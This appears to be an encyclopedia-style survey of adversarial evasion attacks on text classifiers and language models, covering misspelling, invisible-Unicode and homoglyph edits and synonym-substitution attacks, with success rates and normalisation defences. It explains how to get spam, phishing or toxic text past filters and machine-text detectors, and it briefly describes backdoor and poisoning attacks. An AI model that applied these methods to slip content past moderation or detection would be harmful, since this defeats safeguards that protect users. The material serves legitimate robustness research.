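# Adversarial evasion attacks on text classifiers, and the TextAttack and ART toolkits

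## What an evasion attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a message as spam or legitimate, a comment as abusive or acceptable, or a film review as positive or negative. An evasion attack edits the writing so that the trained classifier assigns the wrong label but a human reader would still assign the right one. Spammers were doing this by hand before researchers had a theory of it. Since about 2016, most of the research has concerned neural networks, and the typical attack is now a program that tries edits until the label changes.

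The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a neural network combines the embeddings into one score per label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

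*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes a small film-review classifier of this kind. Its dictionary held 10,000 frequent words and one shared entry for all the others, so the classifier could not tell one unusual spelling from another. Each entry had an embedding of 128 numbers. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, ran over the embeddings, and the classifier averaged the results before the softmax. BERT, a larger language model from Google that researchers adapt to classification, breaks rare words into fragments instead of giving them a shared entry, but the route from text to probabilities is the same.

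### The definition

Let f be the classifier under attack, called the victim model, and let x be a text that f correctly labels as y, so f(x) = y. Let A(x) be the set of edited versions of x that the attacker may use. An adversarial example is a text x′ in A(x) for which f(x′) ≠ y, although a human would still label x′ as y.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the open-source toolkit of that name, gives an example. A BERT sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, changed "perfect" to "spotless", and the classifier labelled the new sentence negative with 100% probability. Any English reader would still take the review as positive. The classifier's probability didn't reveal the error, since it was at least as high for the wrong label as for the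 right one.

An edited text is an adversarial example only if a human reader would still give it the original label, a condition that is easy to forget. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025), an overview of the field, illustrates word-level attacks by changing "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". That edit reverses the meaning, so a classifier that switches its label is correct, and the edited sentence is not an adversarial example.

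The definition also requires that the correct label stay the same, which is not quite the same as preserving meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In sentiment or spam classification, text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its label, so most attacks try to preserve meaning. An attack program tests thousands of candidates, too many for a person to check, so it relies on automatic similarity tests. Researchers disagree about how well those tests match human judgment.

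### Why text differs from images

Adversarial examples against deep networks first became famous in image recognition, where attacks depend on changing the input by tiny amounts, which text doesn't allow. A pixel's brightness is a number, so an attacker can change thousands of pixels at once by amounts so small that the picture looks the same. The attacker decides whether to brighten or darken each pixel by using the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each input number affects the model's error.

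A word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. The point halfway between the embeddings of "perfect" and "spotless" doesn't correspond to any word, so an attacker who submits text can't submit it. Papernot and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they adapted a gradient method from images to text, and they had to use the dictionary word closest to the direction that the gradient indicated.

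Every edit to text is also visible, so the natural test for images, whether anyone can see the difference, would rule out every attack on text. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on a reader. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, stress that replacing a single word can drastically change a document's meaning. For example, adding one "not" reverses a verdict, while replacing five words with carefully chosen synonyms may preserve it.

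The attacker then has to search a finite but very large set of variants. A 20-word sentence with ten permitted substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ variants, or about 7 × 10²⁰, counting the original. No attacker can try them all, so much of the research on these attacks is about which ones to try.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The two are the same when there are only two labels, but they differ greatly for a classifier that sorts news into a dozen topics, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success but not the reverse.

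The attacker's knowledge comes in levels:

- With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. Anyone who downloads an openly published classifier has this.
- With score-based access, the attacker can submit texts and read the output probabilities, as with a commercial service that returns a confidence figure.
- With hard-label access, the attacker learns only the predicted label. A spammer who mails a test account and checks which folder the message lands in is in this position.

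The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for the field. In the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) class both score-based and hard-label attacks as black-box, and call the latter "decision-based". They call cases between white-box and black-box "gray-box", such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights. They defend white-box access, a strong assumption, as a way to test a system against the worst case. The levels also overlap, because an attacker without access to the weights can train a substitute model, attack that with gradients, and hope that the resulting adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they fool the real target too.

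NIST's taxonomy distinguishes evasion from poisoning by when the attack happens. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples or tampers with the model itself. Evasion happens after deployment and doesn't change the model. For example, an attacker could poison a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives by sending messages meant to corrupt its next round of training. To evade the filter, the attacker would instead send a message meant to get past the current version. Backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later adds it to inputs they want the model to misclassify.

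### The parts of an attack and the measures of its success

Morris and colleagues break an attack on a language model into four parts, and most published attacks on text classifiers fit the scheme:

- The goal function decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded, and supplies the score that guides it.
- The transformation generates candidate edits, for example by swapping a word for a neighbour in a thesaurus.
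- The constraints reject candidates that are not valid edits, for example those that change a word's part of speech.
- The search method decides which candidates to try and which to keep.

The transformation and the constraints together determine the set A(x) defined above, and the search method looks for a member of A(x) that satisfies the goal function. An attack can have a higher reported success rate because it searches better or because its constraints are looser, but only better search is an improvement.

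Two figures summarise most experiments. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose label the attack flips. Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the model still classifies correctly once the attack has been tried. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly, a clean accuracy of 90%. The attack skips the 100 texts that the model already gets wrong, since there is nothing left to flip. If it succeeds on 80% of the other 900, it flips 720 and leaves 180, so accuracy under attack is 18%. In general:

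accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Counting the 100 original mistakes as successful attacks would raise the success rate to 82% and credit the attacker with the model's ordinary errors. Both the attack success rate and the accuracy under attack are needed. A weaker classifier with 70% clean accuracy and a 75% attack success rate has 17.5% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the first classifier, even though its correct answers were somewhat harder to overturn.

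TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* shows a run of DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, against an LSTM classifier on 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 reviews wrong before the attack. DeepWordBug flipped its prediction on 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier still got 29 of the 200 reviews right, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%.

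The page also reports an average perturbation rate of 15.5%. This is the share of words changed in a successful adversarial example, and it amounts to roughly three words in a review of typical length (19 words). Each success took an average of 32.7 queries, or calls to the victim model. The number of queries matters because a real service may charge for them, limit them or detect them.

Accuracy under attack can overstate or understate a model's robustness. A search may miss adversarial examples that exist, so a better search could lower the figure. Loose constraints allow edits that would change the label a human gives the text, which makes the model look more fragile than it is.

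### From spam filters to neural networks

The first sustained work on evading text classifiers concerned spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that spammers fooled filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and that each repair to the filters prompted new tricks. They modelled the contest as a game in which the spammer incurs a cost for each change to a message and gains something if the message gets through. The spammer's best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that crosses the filter's threshold, and to give up if that cost exceeds the gain. The cost limits how much the spammer will change a message, as constraints do in later attacks, because an advertisement that is changed too much no longer sells anything.

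Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, dropped that assumption. They studied two filters trained on mail that Hotmail users had labelled, one of them a naive Bayes filter, which adds up a weight for every word in the message:

weight of word w = log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Words more common in legitimate mail than in spam have negative weights, so a spammer can append them to offset the spam-associated words the message needs.

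Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. Adding 150 or fewer words from the best list for each filter was enough to get half of the blocked spam through, without any feedback from the filter.

The number of added words fell to 30 when the attacker had feedback from the filter. Lowd and Meek's procedure turns a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the filter's label changes. The attacker then adds dictionary words one at a time to this message, which is just barely on the spam side, and lists any word that changes the label back to "legitimate". This would now be called a hard-label attack. It also shows that an adversarial example need not be a small edit, since a reader can still recognize an advertisement with 30 unrelated words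 at the end.

Neural text models came under attack a decade later. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues used white-box access to make their film-review classifier mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews, which averaged 71 words, by changing about 9 words in each. Before the attack, the classifier labelled all of those reviews correctly, but only 78% of unseen ones. The method had no constraint on meaning or grammar, so one altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", with "Excellent" in place of "I".

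The next attacks used more careful methods to choose which words to change. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, found the influential parts of a text, either from gradients or by masking pieces and watching the output, and then inserted, modified or removed material there. They could make both character-level and word-level networks predict a label of their choice. Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, ranked words by their contribution to the predicted label and worked down the list, deleting influential adverbs and replacing other words or adding words next to them until the label changed.

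In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier using only its output probabilities. They replaced at most 20% of a review's words with near-synonyms that fitted the context, which changed the classifier's prediction for 97% of the correctly classified film reviews they attacked. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

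Film reviews are convenient test material, but hardly anyone has a reason to disguise one. People have a motive to evade a classifier when it would otherwise block, demote or report their text. They include spammers, phishers and people who post abuse on moderated forums. Dalvi and colleagues add fraudsters and webmasters who want a better place in search results, and Morris and colleagues mention a plagiarist trying to evade a plagiarism checker. The plagiarist needs flawless grammar, while a spammer can use "vi@gra" as long as customers understand it.

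Attackers seldom seem to need an elaborate search. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector that judges phishing pages by their appearance. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation.

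## Edits to characters and to text encoding

The simplest transformation is a misspelling, such as "vi@gra". It can fool a classifier because changing one character can give the neural network completely different tokens.

### How a typo hides a word

If a classifier has a fixed dictionary, like Papernot and colleagues' film-review LSTM, it replaces every word outside the dictionary with the same unknown-word token, so misspelling "terrible" is much like blanking it out. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that an attacker can do this easily, because there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters and a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. A random misspelling therefore almost never produces another word in the dictionary.

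BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, splits an unfamiliar word by repeatedly taking the longest fragment in its vocabulary that matches the start of what remains. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, give the example of a typist who hits "e" instead of the neighbouring "r" in "nature". WordPiece keeps "nature" as a single token but splits "natuee" into "nat", "##ue" and "##e", where ## marks a fragment that continues a word. BERT then receives three embeddings that, even combined, are unrelated to the meaning of "nature".

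Splitting a word does no harm by itself. WordPiece also splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "##s", which together keep the meaning. Some typos are harmless for the same reason. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s", so the informative part of the word stays intact.

Kumar and colleagues replaced random characters in film reviews with characters from neighbouring keys. When they changed 5% of the characters, BERT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.93 to 0.79. At 15% it fell to 0.51, about what guessing would give, even though they had fine-tuned BERT on reviews with the same noise. In *Adv-BERT*, one typo per review cut BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0% when it was in the most influential word, but only to 86.1% when it was in a random word.

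### Misspelling as an attack

DeepWordBug is the work of Gao and colleagues. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, extended the idea to commercial services, and Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, used misspellings to test a defence. The three attacks use similar edits:

| Edit | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Pruthi and colleagues |
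|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | a random letter ("Articst") | a space ("f oolish") | a letter inside the word |
| Deletion | "Artst" | "folish" | "dwnbeat" |
| Swap of neighbours | "Artsit" | "fooilsh" | "beuatiful" |
| Substitution | a random letter ("Arxist") | a similar-looking character ("fo0lish") or a neighbouring key | a neighbouring key |

DeepWordBug and TextBugger first estimate which words matter most to the output, while Pruthi and colleagues try every permitted edit.

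Gao and colleagues used DeepWordBug to attack an LSTM that takes words as input and a convolutional network that takes characters, on eight datasets of news, reviews, questions and other texts. They limited the edit distance to 30 per text, counting each inserted, deleted or substituted character as one and each swap as two. With the best word ranking for each model, the attack cut the LSTM's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, and the convolutional network's by 48%.

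A limit of 30 edits is high for a short text. Against the LSTM, DeepWordBug puts each edit in a different word and uses all 30, so it misspells about three-quarters of the words in the average news item, which has 41 words. The LSTM's accuracy on the news items fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, but any reader would notice something wrong with the text. The result on a spam dataset is more informative, because 30 edits covered only 16% of the words in an average email and accuracy still fell from 96.4% to 25.8%. When Gao and colleagues misspelt random words instead, accuracy fell only to 67.8%.

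TextBugger usually needed far fewer edits. Besides editing characters, it can replace a word with a near-synonym, and it picks whichever option lowers the classifier's confidence most. Li and colleagues didn't limit the number of edits, but they required a score of at least 0.8 on an automatic test of similarity between the original and altered texts. On film reviews averaging 216 words, the attack succeeded every time against Amazon's sentiment service, changing only 1.2% of the words (two or three per review), and every time against Microsoft's, changing 5.7%. Its success rate against Google's sentiment service was lower, at 70.1%. It succeeded 60.1% of the time against Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity.

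Li and colleagues also asked people to label 500 original and 500 altered texts. The participants gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They noticed about 30% of the added errors and 38% of the errors that were already there.

A later comparison, *ReinforceBug* (2021), reports less favourable results for TextBugger, which changed more than 59% of the words on average and altered nearly 98% of the web links in a set of tweets. The paper calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate, because a phisher gains nothing from a message whose link no longer works.

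Pruthi and colleagues set the tightest budget, one or two characters per sentence. They edited only the inner letters of words, and they left alone short words and common function words such as "the". Their victim models, BERT and three LSTMs, labelled film reviews as positive or negative:

| Victim model and its input | No attack | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word fragments | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
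| LSTM, words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| LSTM, words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| LSTM, characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |

With two labels, random guessing would score about 50%. In a small check, 48 of 50 altered reviews kept their sentiment for a human reader.

BERT and the character-level LSTM, which take word fragments and letters as input, coped worse with typos than the word-level LSTM. The word-level LSTM converts nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" to the same unknown-word token, so the attacker can do little more than hide the word from the model. For the other two models, each misspelling is a different input, and the attacker can try them all and keep the most damaging.

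This also explains why the type of edit made little difference in Gao and colleagues' attack on a word-level LSTM but a large difference in attacks on BERT. One swap lowered BERT's accuracy to 64.1%, whereas one inserted letter, which gives the attacker many more options, lowered it to 46.2%. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the character-level network lost less accuracy than the word-level one, probably because DeepWordBug makes one random change at each chosen place without comparing alternatives.

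### Edits that readers can't see

Readers can spot a misspelling if they look for it, but an attacker can also change the stored text while leaving its appearance alone. A computer stores text as a series of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters, and a font turns them into shapes on a screen. People read the shapes, while the classifier receives the code points. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to exploit this gap:

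- Look-alike letters, or homoglyphs, are different characters with the same or nearly the same shape. For example, Latin "a" is U+0061 and Cyrillic "а" is U+0430, so an English word with the Cyrillic letter is a misspelling to the tokenizer.
- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen but can split a word or add an unknown token.
- Reordering codes change the direction in which text appears. They exist so that a document can mix English with Arabic or Hebrew, but an attacker can use them to make a stored "4321" appear as "1234".
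- Deletion codes, such as the backspace, remove a neighbouring character from the display but not from the stored text.

Because the edited text looks the same as the original, or almost the same, a reader will give it the same label, and the attacker needs no similarity test.

Scammers were already using some of these tricks. Boucher and colleagues mention that developers of the SpamAssassin filter discussed zero-width characters in extortion emails in 2018. That same year, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security company discovered that phishers were hiding them in web addresses to get past Microsoft Office 365's filters. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) showed that replacing characters with similar-looking ones sharply lowers neural models' performance but barely affects people.

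Boucher and colleagues tested the four classes on five open-source and three commercial systems. Four of the systems classify text, and the other four translate it or pick out names. An evolutionary search chose up to five edits per text, using only the systems' outputs. Each edit was one invisible character, one look-alike, one letter followed by a backspace, or one reordering, which takes ten extra characters.

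On 250 toxic comments, look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. A single edit sharply reduced the accuracy of a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In a targeted attack on this model, five edits produced the attacker's chosen label in up to 80.0% of cases. The rate without edits was about 33%, because one of the three possible targets is already the correct label. The attack succeeded almost as often with hard-label access (79.6%) as with score-based access.

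Invisible characters had no effect on three of the systems, including IBM's, probably because their tokenizers discard them. With a budget of ten edits, the encoding attacks did about as well against RoBERTa as five attacks that make visible edits, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger. An invisible edit is therefore about as powerful as a visible one, but an attacker can add more of them without making the text look any worse. TextAttack now includes a version of the attack.

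Look-alikes seem to be much less efficient when an attack doesn't search for the best places to put them. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test in which look-alikes replaced a fixed share of the characters in texts given to a RoBERTa classifier that detects machine-written text. When 5% of the characters were replaced, or about 15 per text, 13% of the texts evaded detection. Replacing 20% raised the evasion rate to 41%, and replacing more did not raise it further.

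### Newer tokenizers

Many large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of neighbouring symbols. A BPE tokenizer that falls back on single bytes never needs an unknown-word token, but typos still break words into odd fragments. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares five tokenizers, including those of the Llama and Qwen2.5 models. At the same noise setting, character edits changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word edits did.

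Unusual token fragments do less harm to a model that has learned to interpret them. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), models that had only been pretrained produced garbled replies to ordinary text split into single characters, but versions also trained to follow instructions could still process it. *LiteToken* (2026) reports that altering one token in a question lowered the accuracy of the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models by only 1.8% and 1.0%.

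In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers, then asked them simple questions containing typical errors. The models lost an average of 15% of their accuracy on English questions with typos, look-alike characters, scanning errors or bad spacing. The model with ByT5's tokenizer, which treats each byte as a token, lost only 4% on spelling and grammar mistakes, against an average of 11%, but lost 14% on the noisier questions. Byte-level input is also much longer, so it takes more computation to process. Model size made little difference. In a separate comparison, the average loss was 26% for a model with 300 million parameters and 22% for one with 7 billion.

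None of these experiments had an attacker choose the worst typo, and doing so can reverse the ranking of models. *CharacterBERT* (2020) describes a version of BERT that builds its word embeddings from characters. With random misspellings in 40% of the words, this version beat ordinary BERT by about 5 points, compared with less than 1 point on clean text. But when Pruthi and colleagues chose the typos, models with character-level input were among the most vulnerable. A byte-level tokenizer may help with ordinary mistakes without stopping an attacker who chooses the typos.

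Attackers can also look for characters that large models don't recognise. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models often identify the character a look-alike stands for, but that most failed on one look-alike of "7" that people read easily.

### Normalisation and filtering

A defender can undo many encoding edits by applying Unicode normalisation, which converts equivalent characters to one standard version, before the text reaches the tokenizer. Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence, which *Data interference* (2025) calls "canonical" and "compatibility". Canonical equivalents are different ways to store the same character, such as "é" as one code point or as "e" plus a separate accent. Compatibility equivalents may look different, such as a plain "a" and a bold mathematical "a". The normalisation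 forms NFC and NFD cover only canonical equivalents, while NFKC and NFKD cover both kinds.

NFKC is effective against styled letters. In Altıntaş and colleagues' tests, the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average on styled Unicode text, but the model with XGLM's tokenizer, which applies NFKC, lost only 11%. NFKC also discards information, such as when it turns "x²" into "x2". A classifier can limit the harm by normalising its own copy of a message and leaving the original for readers.

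Normalisation doesn't remove the other encoding edits. Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" are different letters, so no normalisation form converts one into the other, and all four forms keep zero-width spaces, direction codes and backspaces. Boucher and colleagues therefore suggest deleting invisible characters, applying the backspaces, reordering the stored text to match the display, and replacing rare look-alikes with their common counterparts. They consider the last step the hardest because Unicode is so large, although the Unicode Consortium publishes lists of easily confused characters.

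They also tested a defence against all four classes, which draws the text as an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. For a translation model, this stopped every attack using invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those using look-alikes. It also lowered the model's score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the text.

Filtering can damage legitimate text, especially in languages other than English. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) points out that Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner in certain prefixes, suffixes and compound words. Deleting it joins letters that should stay separate. Some emoji, such as those for families, depend on a similar invisible character. Arabic and Hebrew text sometimes needs direction codes to place English names and numbers correctly, so stripping the codes can scramble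 a sentence. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would corrupt ordinary Russian. A filter could convert only words that mix the two alphabets, but it would then miss an English word spelt entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

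## Replacing words and rewriting sentences

A spellchecker or character filter can't stop an attack that swaps one correctly spelt word for another. Most published attacks of this kind take their substitutes from word embeddings, the WordNet thesaurus, the HowNet dictionary or a language model's predictions. Other attacks rewrite whole sentences.

### Neighbours in counter-fitted vectors

Words with similar embeddings tend to have related meanings, so an attacker can use a word's nearest neighbours as a rough list of synonyms. The list is unreliable because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms appear in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and those of "east" include "west".

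Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected this by moving the finished vectors. They defined the distance d between two vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so d is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Their program adjusts the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties:

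- For each listed pair of antonyms, the penalty is max(0, 1 − d). It pushes the two vectors apart until they are at right angles.
- For each listed pair of synonyms, the penalty is d itself, which pulls the two vectors together.
- For each pair of words that started as close neighbours, the penalty is max(0, new d − old d). It discourages them from drifting apart, so unlisted words tend to follow their neighbours.

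WordNet and a paraphrase database supplied 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Adjusting GloVe's word vectors to fit these pairs raised the correlation between their similarity scores and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. After the adjustment, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler as a baseline for later attacks. TextFooler takes its near-synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, as Alzantot and colleagues did.

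Counter-fitting removes many antonyms from a word's neighbours, but each word still has only one vector, regardless of its sense or the sentence it appears in. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC", neither of which can replace it in "a British film". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where the vectors may suggest "broke" because "poor" can also mean short of money.

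### WordNet and HowNet

WordNet is a database of English words, with synonyms and antonyms recorded by hand. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses it in an attack called PWWS. For each word in the text, PWWS tries every WordNet synonym and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label (*Semantic Stealth*, 2024). The original attack also swaps named entities, such as people and places. TextAttack's version omits these swaps because they require the full dataset and its correct labels in advance.

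A thesaurus seldom lists an antonym as a synonym, but it often has no synonyms for a word. WordNet has none for many proper nouns and few for most other words. It also lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and PWWS doesn't check which sense the writer meant. PWWS could therefore change the "plot" of a film to "patch", because "plot" can also mean a piece of ground.

HowNet gives an attacker more substitute words than WordNet or counter-fitted vectors. It describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) let one word replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gave an average of 11 to 14 substitutes per word, depending on the dataset, compared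 with between 3 and 4 each for WordNet and counter-fitted vectors.

The extra substitutes made the attack more effective. Zang and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, using the same simple search for each source of substitutes. The success rate was 56.2% with counter-fitted vectors and a language-model filter, 64.6% with WordNet and 74.8% with HowNet.

However, 2,000 units can't capture every difference in meaning, so many of the extra substitutes are related words rather than synonyms. For example, HowNet offers "ham" and "popcorn" for "pie". A review that mentions ham instead of pie is usually just as positive, but the same swap can change the correct label in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, is contradicted by it, or neither. Zang and colleagues attacked both kinds of classifier but had people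 check the labels only for sentiment.

### Words proposed by a masked language model

BERT is a masked language model, which means it was trained to predict hidden words. An attacker can hide a word in a text and use BERT's predictions as replacements. The predictions depend on the rest of the sentence, so they usually fit its grammar and topic.

A replacement word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that "bad" fits "the food was ___" as well as "good" does. Once the attacker has hidden the original word, a masked language model can't tell which of the two the writer used. Masked models have the same weakness that counter-fitting was meant to repair in word embeddings, because both learn from the contexts in which words appear.

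Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, therefore takes BERT's 50 best guesses and discards those that change an automatic similarity score too much. When replacing a word, it also discards guesses that are a different part of speech. BAE can also insert a new word beside an existing one, and its strongest mode combines replacement and insertion. On MR, another set of short film reviews, a BERT classifier started with 85.3% accuracy. Replacement alone lowered this to 44.1%, insertion alone to 32.1%, and the two together to 19.2%. TextFooler lowered it to 30.7%, so BAE's replacements were less effective than TextFooler's, and BAE's advantage came from the inserted words.

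*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) avoids some reversals by leaving the original word visible. If an attacker hides "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might as easily predict "dog", but its predictions tend to be closer in meaning to "cat" when the word stays in place. The method is also faster because a single run of BERT gives candidates for every position in the text.

For words that BERT splits into fragments, BERT-Attack combines BERT's predictions for each fragment, converts the combinations back into words, and keeps those that BERT rates most probable. Skipping these words raised a BERT classifier's accuracy under attack on Yelp reviews from 5.1% to 7.1%.

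For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some antonyms and irrelevant words still get through, as do subtler changes. In one of their examples, the classifier compares "Some rooms have balconies" with "All of the rooms have balconies off of them". The attack changes "some" to "many", and the label changes from contradiction to neutral. "Many" means something different from "some", so a careful reader might change the label as well.

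CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, uses RoBERTa as its masked model and has three kinds of edit:

- Replace hides one word and fills the gap, so "fantastic" might become "amazing".
- Insert opens a gap between two words and fills it, so "I recommend" might become "I highly recommend".
- Merge hides two neighbouring words behind a single gap, so "New York" might become "Seattle" or just "York".

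For each possible edit, CLARE keeps only the words to which the masked language model assigns a high enough probability and that leave the text similar enough to the original. It then chooses the word that minimizes the classifier's probability for the correct label. BERT-Attack only replaces words, so it never changes their number, and BAE inserts words only next to the word it is attacking. CLARE can make any of its edits anywhere, but it merges only noun phrases and edits each position at most once.

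Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the three edits separately against a BERT classifier that sorts news items from the AG News dataset into four topics. Insertion alone succeeded on 68.1% of the texts, replacement on 66.7%, merging on 47.2%, and all three together on 79.1%. Removing the requirement that a word be likely in context raised the success rate to 95.7% but introduced about four times as many grammatical errors.

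Inserted words can change the meaning even though all the original words remain. In one of CLARE's examples, a woman says a magic word "but nothing happened", and the classifier must decide how this relates to the claim that she was frustrated because the spell didn't work. CLARE inserts "unexpected" to make "nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier's label changes from neutral to contradiction. The new sentence could mean that the spell worked as expected, in which case the new label is reasonable.

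### The four sources compared

Zang and colleagues looked up substitutes for "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped". They didn't try a masked model, so the last row of this table shows words that one might plausibly suggest:

| Source | Candidates for "pie" | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors with a language-model filter | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake | includes words that are only loosely related |
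| WordNet | none | has no entry to offer |
| HowNet | cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, cake, pizza, chocolate and over 50 more | treats many foods as equivalent |
| Masked language model (illustration) | glass, serving, empty | fits the gap but ignores the original word |

A news item that both TextFooler and CLARE attacked shows how the sources differ in practice. In the original, Sprint may use a network "the chipmaker is building to deliver live television" to its mobile phone customers. In TextFooler's version, the chipmaker "is consolidation to doing viva television". CLARE replaces "the chipmaker" with "Qualcomm", the company's name, and "live" with "cable". Its version is fluent, but changing "live" to "cable" changes the meaning of the news item.

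The table below gives a main result for each attack, with BERT as the victim model throughout. IMDB is a collection of film reviews. The TextFooler figures come from Li, Ma and colleagues, and the PWWS figures from Zang and colleagues. For TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack, the success rate is calculated from the accuracy before and after the attack.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Dataset | Success rate | Perturbation rate |
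|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | IMDB | 85.0% | 6.1% |
| PWWS | WordNet | IMDB | 73.0% | 4.5% |
| Zang and colleagues | HowNet | IMDB | 98.7% | 3.7% |
| BAE, replacing and inserting | masked model | IMDB | 81.2% | – |
| BERT-Attack | masked model | IMDB | 87.5% | 4.4% |
| CLARE | masked model | Yelp | 79.7% | 10.3% |

Garg and Ramakrishnan measured how BAE's success depends on the maximum perturbation rate. On TREC, a set of short questions, the classifiers were fairly robust when BAE changed up to 20% of the words. The attack stopped improving at 40% to 50%, or only three or four words.

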